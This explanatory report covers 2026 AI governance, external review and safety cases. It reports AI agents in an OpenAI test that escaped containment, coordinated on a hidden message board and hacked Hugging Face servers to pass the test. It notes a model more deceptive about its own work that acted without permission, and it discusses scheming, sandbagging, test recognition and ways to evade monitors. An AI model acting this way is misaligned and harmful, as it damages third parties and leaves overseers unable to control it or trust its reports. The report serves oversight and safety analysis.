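# Internal governance reform at AI developers and the external review of safety cases

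## Who decides whether an AI model is safe enough

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. As of late 2026, these companies decide for themselves whether each new model is safe enough to keep training, to give to their own staff and to release to the public. Outside groups test some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. No law requires the tests, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

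Internal governance means the rules, bodies and people inside a company that determine what it trains, uses and releases, and that others can hold accountable for those decisions. At Anthropic, it includes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). In an external review, people the developer does not employ examine its models, safety arguments or conduct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, did this when it tested OpenAI's Astra model before the public could use it.

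A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Somebody then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A decision right is the formal power to approve, delay or stop training, internal use or release. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate holds the decision right over release, according to Stokel-Walker.

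A reviewer can have very good access to a model but no authority to decide whether it is safe enough, and most of the current dispute stems from this.

### From training run to release

OpenAI describes three stages for its models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, staff train and test a model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, customers can use it. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, is a useful example because OpenAI wrote about it at several points in this process.

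In early August, a few days of internal evaluations suggested that Astra had become much better at cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It cited "expert assessments" alongside its own tests but did not name the experts. Government agencies and selected AI safety organisations were also to test the model, but OpenAI decided on the pause before they had done so.

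The next body is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, ranks above them and can halt a release. OpenAI wrote in November that the advisory group and the SSC "may" review and oversee its determinations, so it is unclear which decisions reach them, or how often.

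OpenAI wrote the threshold for its Astra model, ran most of the tests and judged the result. Before employees could use Astra, it had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as people intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the precautions for Astra and similar models. Meanwhile, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed one large run until 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level and said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The company released the model two days later.

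SecureBio, an outside evaluator, had agreed on five business days with Astra, but NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure that the evaluator received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio's findings may still be right, but four days of work can support only narrow ones.

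Government acted mostly before and after these events. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on conditions that included the SSC's power to halt releases. In the weeks when OpenAI was deciding about Astra, government agencies served as invited testers. California filed a lawsuit in November 2026.

Internal governance can also stop a release. In late September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI writer Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, which may be accurate. But outsiders learned of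 the decision from the company, and they have no way of knowing how many closer decisions ended in a release.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, many AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer, broke into its systems from inside a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and around 700 that joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and got into OpenAI's own internal systems. As far as OpenAI could establish, they were looking for ways to pass the test.

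The signs went back two months, to the first message on the board, which OpenAI's own chronology in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates to 12 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. They repaired the service, the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

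The break-in at Hugging Face followed on 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it, and the company made it public on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, did not detect unusual activity in its own network until 19 July, about a week after the break-in. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

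Axios quotes OpenAI's concession that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Not For Private Gain is harsher, calling the hack foreseeable and avoidable. It notes that OpenAI's monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations, and that nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC had heard of the earlier containment failures. The harsher judgment has a good deal in its favor. Whatever else went wrong technically, this was a fairly plain failure of internal governance, because one team had the crucial observation in May and it does not seem to have reached the people with the authority to stop the evaluation in June and July.

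The usual outside testing, which happens before a model's release, would have missed this failure because the main driver of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A reviewer with continuing access to OpenAI's training and evaluation systems might have seen the board in May, but it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on the reviewer's report.

OpenAI afterwards brought in METR and Redwood Research, two outside nonprofits that study AI risk, which published their own analysis on 26 August. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the May observation and the June alert.

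### Complement, substitute or deflection

Internal reform here means changing who holds power inside the company and how they have to use it. People who argue about outside review after this incident tend to hold one of three views on how it relates to internal reform.

One view, held by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is that outside review complements internal reform. On this view, outsiders catch errors that insiders miss, and insiders with decision rights act on what the outsiders find, so neither is much use alone. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published eleven months before the incident, states that such assessments can "complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes and corporate governance mechanisms". The Forum gives outside assessors three jobs. They can confirm the developer's work, for instance by rerunning its tests or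 checking whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. They can challenge the same safety claims using their own methods. They can also provide expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

The assessor makes no decisions in any of these jobs, and the Forum lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Its statement is therefore a useful concession to critics, since a member company cannot credibly cite outside testing as a reason to leave its governance unchanged. But the statement does not show that the governance is sound. Outside work cannot complement internal governance if the people with decision rights ignore it.

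A bolder idea is that external review could substitute for internal reform. If evaluators with permanent access had spotted the message board in May and reported it directly to someone who could stop the run, OpenAI might have had less need for a better internal channel for such warnings. The White House accord of 29 September reflects a similar hope. In it, executives of six technology companies promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR took the accord as a signal that no government regulation was coming for now. Here the evaluator stands in for a regulator more than for a board, but it still needs some way to make companies act on its findings.

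Critics fear deflection, in which cooperation with outsiders reduces the pressure for internal reform but does not substitute for it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard on the first year after the restructuring, grades OpenAI as meeting "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It objects that the nonprofit's board has almost the same members as the board of the business it is supposed to control. It says that even the appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board looked "less like proactive governance and more like a PR move". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Letting an outside group test a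 model for a week does not fix a company's culture.

Christiano's account is closer to the complement view. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) says that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. It also says that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" and not take his joining the board as proof of anything.

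On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, asking a court to order changes in its business practices. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on the same day, which looks at first like deflection. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson responds to the suit by pointing to steps OpenAI had already taken, including independent reports. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the new programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

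The shared date proves little, though. Agreements with four organisations presumably take weeks to negotiate, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking them to its commitments under the White House accord. More importantly, California sued anyway. Deflection would mean that someone who would otherwise have pressed for internal change eased off, and a shortfall in the outside programme is not evidence of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four agreements while insisting that they did not meet Altman's earlier pledge.

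By the end of November, the debate had turned to rules for the whole industry. OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, with a first threshold based on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This would be a real constraint if someone other than the developer could apply it. OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might have, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published capability scores to help set a common measure, but they came from its internal code and third parties cannot check them.

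### Main events, July to December 2026

- 11–12 July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models carried it out.
- 7 August: OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and pauses some internal work.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report on the incident; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs.
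- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- 9 September: Paul Christiano announces that he is joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its SSC.
- 12 September: Altman follows Anthropic in pledging to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with continuing access.
- Late September: OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models after another agent gets past its internet restrictions.
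- 28 September: OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before frontier training runs continue, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*; news breaks that it has dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 29 September: Executives of six companies sign the White House accord.
- 16 November: California sues OpenAI; OpenAI names its first four embedded assessors.
- 19 November: Anthropic becomes a publicly traded company.
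- 30 November: OpenAI proposes industry-wide capability limits, hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents legislative proposals on the pace of AI development.

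## How a safety case is built

In September, OpenAI called for documentation before any frontier training run continues. Ideally, this would take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft decades before anyone wrote one for an AI model, so there is a long record of how they go wrong.

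### From the top claim to the evidence

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper applying the idea to AI, Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use. The sketch has nearly all the parts of a safety case, but they do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk in that setting. The sketch defines an unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The claim has to be about an outcome, because reporting that a developer ran the best available tests does not show that the model is safe. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly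 that it is safe.

Showing from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below one in ten million would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer therefore splits the top claim into sub-claims that people can check. In the sketch, the main sub-claim is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which researchers call an inability argument. The developer breaks this down further into red lines, which are capabilities that the model must not have.

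The evidence must then show that the model does not reach any red line. It includes evaluation results with the scripts that produced them, and a report from external red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also includes a record of how experts chose the red lines and a forecast of how much the model's abilities could grow with later improvements.

In a safety case, an argument connects the evidence to the claims, and it is easy to skip. For example, a developer might have evidence that a model failed a set of virology questions. The developer still has to argue that a model which fails those questions could not help anyone build a weapon, and that step is much easier to get wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a published AI framework that bases the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence,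 without explaining why the evidence is enough.

The argument holds only in a particular context, defined by who can use the model, what it can access and which safeguards are running. For example, a safety case for public release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, invalidates a step in the case. For example, the model may have failed virology questions it could have answered, either because the testers wrote clumsy prompts or because it recognised the test and failed on purpose. In both cases the scores would be accurate but would not support the sub-claim. Other defeaters contradict a claim directly, as when a user shows that the model helped with an attack. The developer can respond with new evidence, a better argument or a narrower claim. If none of these works, someone has to accept the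 remaining risk openly or stop.

A safety case also needs a period of validity, because models and the tools around them keep improving. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for further training using up to 10% of the original run's computation. Once the model exceeds these margins, the developer must prepare a new case. The industry-wide thresholds that OpenAI proposed on 30 November would work similarly. The company prefers to define them using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text) alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A safety case that relied on perplexity alone could therefore go out of date unnoticed.

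A safety case supports a decision, such as whether to build, license or release a system. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the people responsible for the decision then use it. A safety framework cannot replace it, because a framework covers all of a developer's models rather than one. The case also has to justify the framework. If OpenAI showed that a model was below its High threshold, for instance, it would still have to explain why models below High are safe enough to release. This makes safety cases long. Anthropic, which published its own sketches in 2024, expected that a full case "could easily be hundreds of pages long".

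### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues trace the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led critics to conclude that the rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole.

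Explosions and fire killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, setting out the major hazards and how it controlled them. Regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992. The operator had to make the argument because it knew the platform best, but it needed the regulator's acceptance to operate. AI developers also write their own safety cases, but they do not need a regulator to accept them.

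The classic warning about safety cases comes from the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the danger, which was fuel close to a very hot air duct. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

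The process looked respectable, with an expert author, a customer who had to approve the work and an independent adviser. It would have passed a check for the right documents and signatures. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", an exercise that only confirms what people already believe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases. Some AI researchers have since proposed using them alongside safety cases.

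Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how often safety cases prevent accidents and how often they fail as Nimrod's did, and that such evidence is hard to produce given the nature of risk. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, which is some evidence that they work, though practitioners are judging their own method.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his essay in the Atlantic, in which he blames the company's culture and its sprint from launch to launch. He did not think better reports would fix the problem. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account is one former employee's judgement, and a launch report is not a safety case.

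### What the AI versions leave out

Feakins and colleagues compare the AI literature with established safety case practice and find that AI researchers have adopted the term more than the method. They object partly because these researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That precedent doesn't support a safety case that leaves out the techniques those industries rely on.

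The biggest omission in the AI literature is work on the safety case before and after release. The literature mostly treats the case as a justification for release, which a developer writes once the model exists. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one check on those decisions. An AI developer makes the corresponding decisions before it tests the finished model. They include whether to remove dangerous material from the training data, and whether to build an architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

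Hazard analysis in AI safety cases is also thin. Safety engineers start by identifying everything that could cause harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is and track it in a log. Work on AI safety cases tends to start from catastrophe instead. Feakins and colleagues give the example of goal misspecification, in which a developer trains a model towards something other than what it intended. It is unclear whether this counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides that.

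Some risk always remains, and in established practice a particular person or body, the risk owner, has to accept it or reduce it further. Under the British regulatory standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues point out that if an AI model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity looks infinite, and so does the risk. They suggest that the same standard eases this problem, but this is not very convincing. If the harm really is unlimited, no precaution is ever grossly disproportionate, so the owner could never stop under this standard.

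Feakins and colleagues suggest that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the organisation running it. They read one AI paper as implying the reverse, that arguments from a developer's organisational and training culture are relevant only for low-capability systems. The Hugging Face incident fits their view. A safety case that covered only the model and its sandbox would have omitted the main weakness, which was how OpenAI handled its own team's observation in May.

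The proposed alternative is a diagram whose top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer has to argue separately about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attach evidence to every goal.

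In fairness, much of the work they criticise consists of sketches that their authors called incomplete. Some people also doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is where a developer collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer for a case that starts early, but Greenblatt's objection seems right for one that a company writes in the weeks before a launch.

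### What developers now write

Before it took up safety cases, OpenAI used two documents, which it described in April 2025. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the design of the protections and whether they work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both before it makes its recommendation. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

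The guidelines of 28 September moved the safety argument to an earlier stage, reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The safety cases are to cover alignment training, monitoring and containment, which keeps the model inside its sandbox. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

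*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Once the safety case is complete, someone other than its author writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument (in effect, a search for defeaters) and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to the research head or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. The SSC can see the case, and auditors are to have enough access to verify it.

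The individual veto is the strongest part of the design, because a worried head of safety does not need to persuade two colleagues. But the senior research managers who run the training are also accountable for the safety case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that this responsibility counts in their performance reviews. If the same research head both owns a run and reviews its safety case, one of the three vetoes adds little protection. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that it is not limited to one level of management. He also doubts that completing every item on OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, though he thinks it would be far better than current practice.

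A new security hole that could invalidate OpenAI's safety case also triggers a plan to pause all affected runs, and a run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI promises to publish its findings after serious misalignment incidents, but the guidelines, as 卜 describes them, contain no such promise for the safety case itself, so outsiders would learn most about the argument after it had failed.

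OpenAI partly addressed the complaint about time by starting with training. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment inside and outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The staged reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November fill part of that gap. By then OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It also explained why the argument in a safety case has to change from stage to stage. During training, the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. Once employees give the model access to internal code and the internet, the company has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls.

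The post contains some of the concrete evidence that a safety case needs. IT之家 reports that the model behind OpenAI's late-September pause got its limited internet access through a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, without relying on each research project's own shutdown mechanism. An outsider could test that claim by timing a shutdown, but it is much harder to test whether somebody would give the order.

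Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also written safety cases into their safety frameworks. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind prepares the case itself, and an internal corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. The company does not commit in the framework to publishing the case. Risk Reports, which Anthropic writes and publishes itself, are central to the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. Under an earlier version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Publication lets outsiders challenge the argument, which is an advantage over OpenAI's training cases. All three companies, though, write the argument themselves and decide internally whether to accept it.

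### Three safeguards and one shared flaw

OpenAI's approach depends on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. How much safety the layers add depends on whether they fail for separate reasons.

Suppose that alignment training, containment and monitoring each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that defeats all three at once, and they fail independently in the other 98% of cases, the probability rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is about 21 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw.

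| Assumption | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 0.10% |
| With a 2% chance of a shared flaw | 2.10% |
| Same, but one safeguard is ten times more reliable | 2.01% |
| Same as the second row, but the shared flaw has a 1% chance | 1.10% |

Making the monitor ten times more reliable would barely reduce the chance that all three safeguards fail together, while halving the chance of the shared flaw would nearly halve it. Testing each safeguard separately would do little to reveal the flaw, since each would fail 11.8% of the time instead of 10%, a difference that is easy to miss or put down to chance. If the developer tested all three together, it would expect about 21 joint failures in 1,000 trials, instead of the one expected if failures were independent.

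That works only if the flaw appears during tests, and the most worrying flaws might not. OpenAI's guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, recommend that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could pass its alignment evaluation. The guidelines also recommend using versions of the model to attack its own sandbox and find the gaps, but such a model could leave one unreported. Monitors read the model's written reasoning, which could contain nothing suspicious during tests. The developer would then have three reassuring results, all of which depend on the assumption that the model behaves the same way when the stakes are real.

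The shared flaw can also be human, as when one on-call team handles the alerts from every safeguard and has learned to dismiss them. A shared flaw can grow over time, too. OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom. More capable models are presumably also better at escaping sandboxes.

A reviewer therefore has to work out which assumptions each safeguard depends on, then check whether any safeguards share one. Someone who sees only the monitoring results cannot do this, however good their access to the monitor. The author of OpenAI's dissent report could, at least in principle, but works for the same company as the author of the safety case and may well share the assumption that needs questioning.

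## What outside reviewers do with a safety case

Outside reviewers are less likely than a developer's own staff to share its assumptions. But people use "external review" loosely for at least four different jobs, and a reviewer who does one well can miss a failure that would be obvious to someone doing another.

### Four kinds of review

The most familiar job is testing, in which outsiders run a model on a set of tasks and report what it can do and how it behaves, as SecureBio did with Astra. They can also test safeguards. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026, each three weeks long, in which outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities both times. But people who test only a model or a monitor do not learn what the staff do with the results. For example, OpenAI's monitoring tool worked in June,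 but the on-call team did not stop the evaluation.

Outside reviewers read the developer's safety case, or something close to one, and assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Access to the model helps but is not essential. A good reviewer will find gaps in the reasoning but cannot tell from the document whether anyone relied on it. A company could write a sound safety case, file it and release the model for other reasons.

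A compliance review is narrower and checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a proposal from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, sets out options on six practical matters: who does the review, what information they use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how their findings affect development and deployment, and when the reviews take place. For each, a company can choose a minimalist, more ambitious or comprehensive approach. The reviews are expected to improve compliance and give some reassurance to people inside and outside the company, but they cost money, create security risks and could damage the company's reputation.

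A compliance reviewer has to take the framework as given, even if it requires so little that complying is easy. For example, OpenAI says only that the SSC "may" review its determinations, so a compliance reviewer would have no breach to report if the SSC never did.

An incident investigator starts from a known failure and works back to its causes. This is a great advantage, because the investigator knows where to look and can ask who knew what, and when. But the investigator doesn't learn about failures that have not yet caused an incident, failures that caused one nobody noticed, or decisions made outside the period under investigation.

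### Google DeepMind's case that its model cannot scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

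Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had almost no contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified what the main claim meant before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The team knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, but some members had never worked on a safety case.

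The safety case depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as how its developers deploy and oversee it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks stealth at that level, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
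3. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. This form of argument is also convenient for a developer, who needs to show only that one of the two abilities is missing.

Barrett and colleagues challenged the first premise. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could do great damage if someone had put the relevant information in its instructions, and one with situational awareness but little stealth could persuade staff to loosen the controls. If either ability can be enough, the developer has to show that both are missing, and the reviewers recommend rewriting the argument that way. This would not fully fix the argument, because some of the routes to harm they describe require neither ability.

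In one of these routes, a researcher runs a test in a sandbox that has a powerful internal account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects credentials, sends them outside and establishes itself beyond the company's control. It needs skill at cyberattacks and long-term planning, while stealth would help but isn't essential. The reviewers add that staff who notice something odd may delay a shutdown because it is unclear who has the authority. The scenario resembles an incident that happened less than three months after the paper's date of 23 April 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face. The reviewers weren't predicting that incident, since they were writing about Google DeepMind and rated the scenario only moderately plausible. But they found the scenario by drawing up their own list of what could go wrong, and would have missed it if they had only checked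 the developer's list.

### Severe harm without stealth

The main claim of the safety case is that the model could not cause "severe harm", but Google DeepMind did not define the term. In other work, it described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left society to decide the threshold. That is understandable in a research paper, but a reviewer cannot check a claim whose key term is undefined. Barrett and colleagues therefore chose their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

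The reviewers also had to guess at the setting. The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products such as Android and Chrome that billions of people use. The same model poses very different risks when it writes code for Android than when it writes code for a research team.

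Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans. The diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for this, but the reviewers found a short paragraph and no worked examples.

They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because a single change went through an ordinary channel and the ordinary controls failed.

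These examples are good but slightly weaker than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. More importantly, both cases were accidents. Google DeepMind could reply that its premise is about deliberate sabotage, which oversight might catch more often than honest mistakes. But a saboteur can make a harmful change look like an honest mistake, and CrowdStrike shows how much damage one such change can do. CrowdStrike is therefore still a counter-example, but applying it to a misaligned model requires this extra step in the argument.

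### What the tests could support

The second premise, that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities, rests on tests. The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the premise were true than if it were false. They were right to ask this, because a model might fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability, such as poor planning or clumsy use of tools.

The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini does badly on Google DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the tested abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had run eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine measured essentially the same thing, so there were about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, two gave meaningful support and two others gave weak evidence to the contrary. Most tests also examined the model alone, whereas an employee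 would use it with tools, memory and access to other systems.

Another problem is sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. A model that can scheme has an obvious reason to do badly on a test of that ability. Google DeepMind acknowledged this problem, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out and no technique that reduced it, so the safety case partly assumes what it sets out to show.

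The reviewers turned their main objections into three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion, and it does not try to prove that harm will happen.

The objection to the testing goes beyond the flaws in these particular tests. Engineers typically have to show that a system capable of severe harm has a failure probability of around one in a billion, and nobody knows how to do that just by watching the system's behaviour from outside. No current AI model could meet this standard. If it is too strict for AI models, somebody has to say what the right standard is, and Google DeepMind did not.

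Another counter-case is that human oversight is unreliable. Models work faster than employees and produce more than people can read, and thousands of copies of a model can share the same flaw. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The people checking the output also get tired, work to deadlines and trust the tool more over time.

The remaining counter-case matters most for internal reform. Barrett and colleagues argue that test results alone, however good, cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. The developer also has to show that it controls changes to the model, that nobody (including the model) can tamper with the tests, that its safety staff are competent, and that someone has the authority to veto a deployment under commercial pressure. The reviewers were assessing a paper about a model but ended up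 asking for evidence about the company, which makes it hard to argue that external review could replace internal governance.

### What the review was worth

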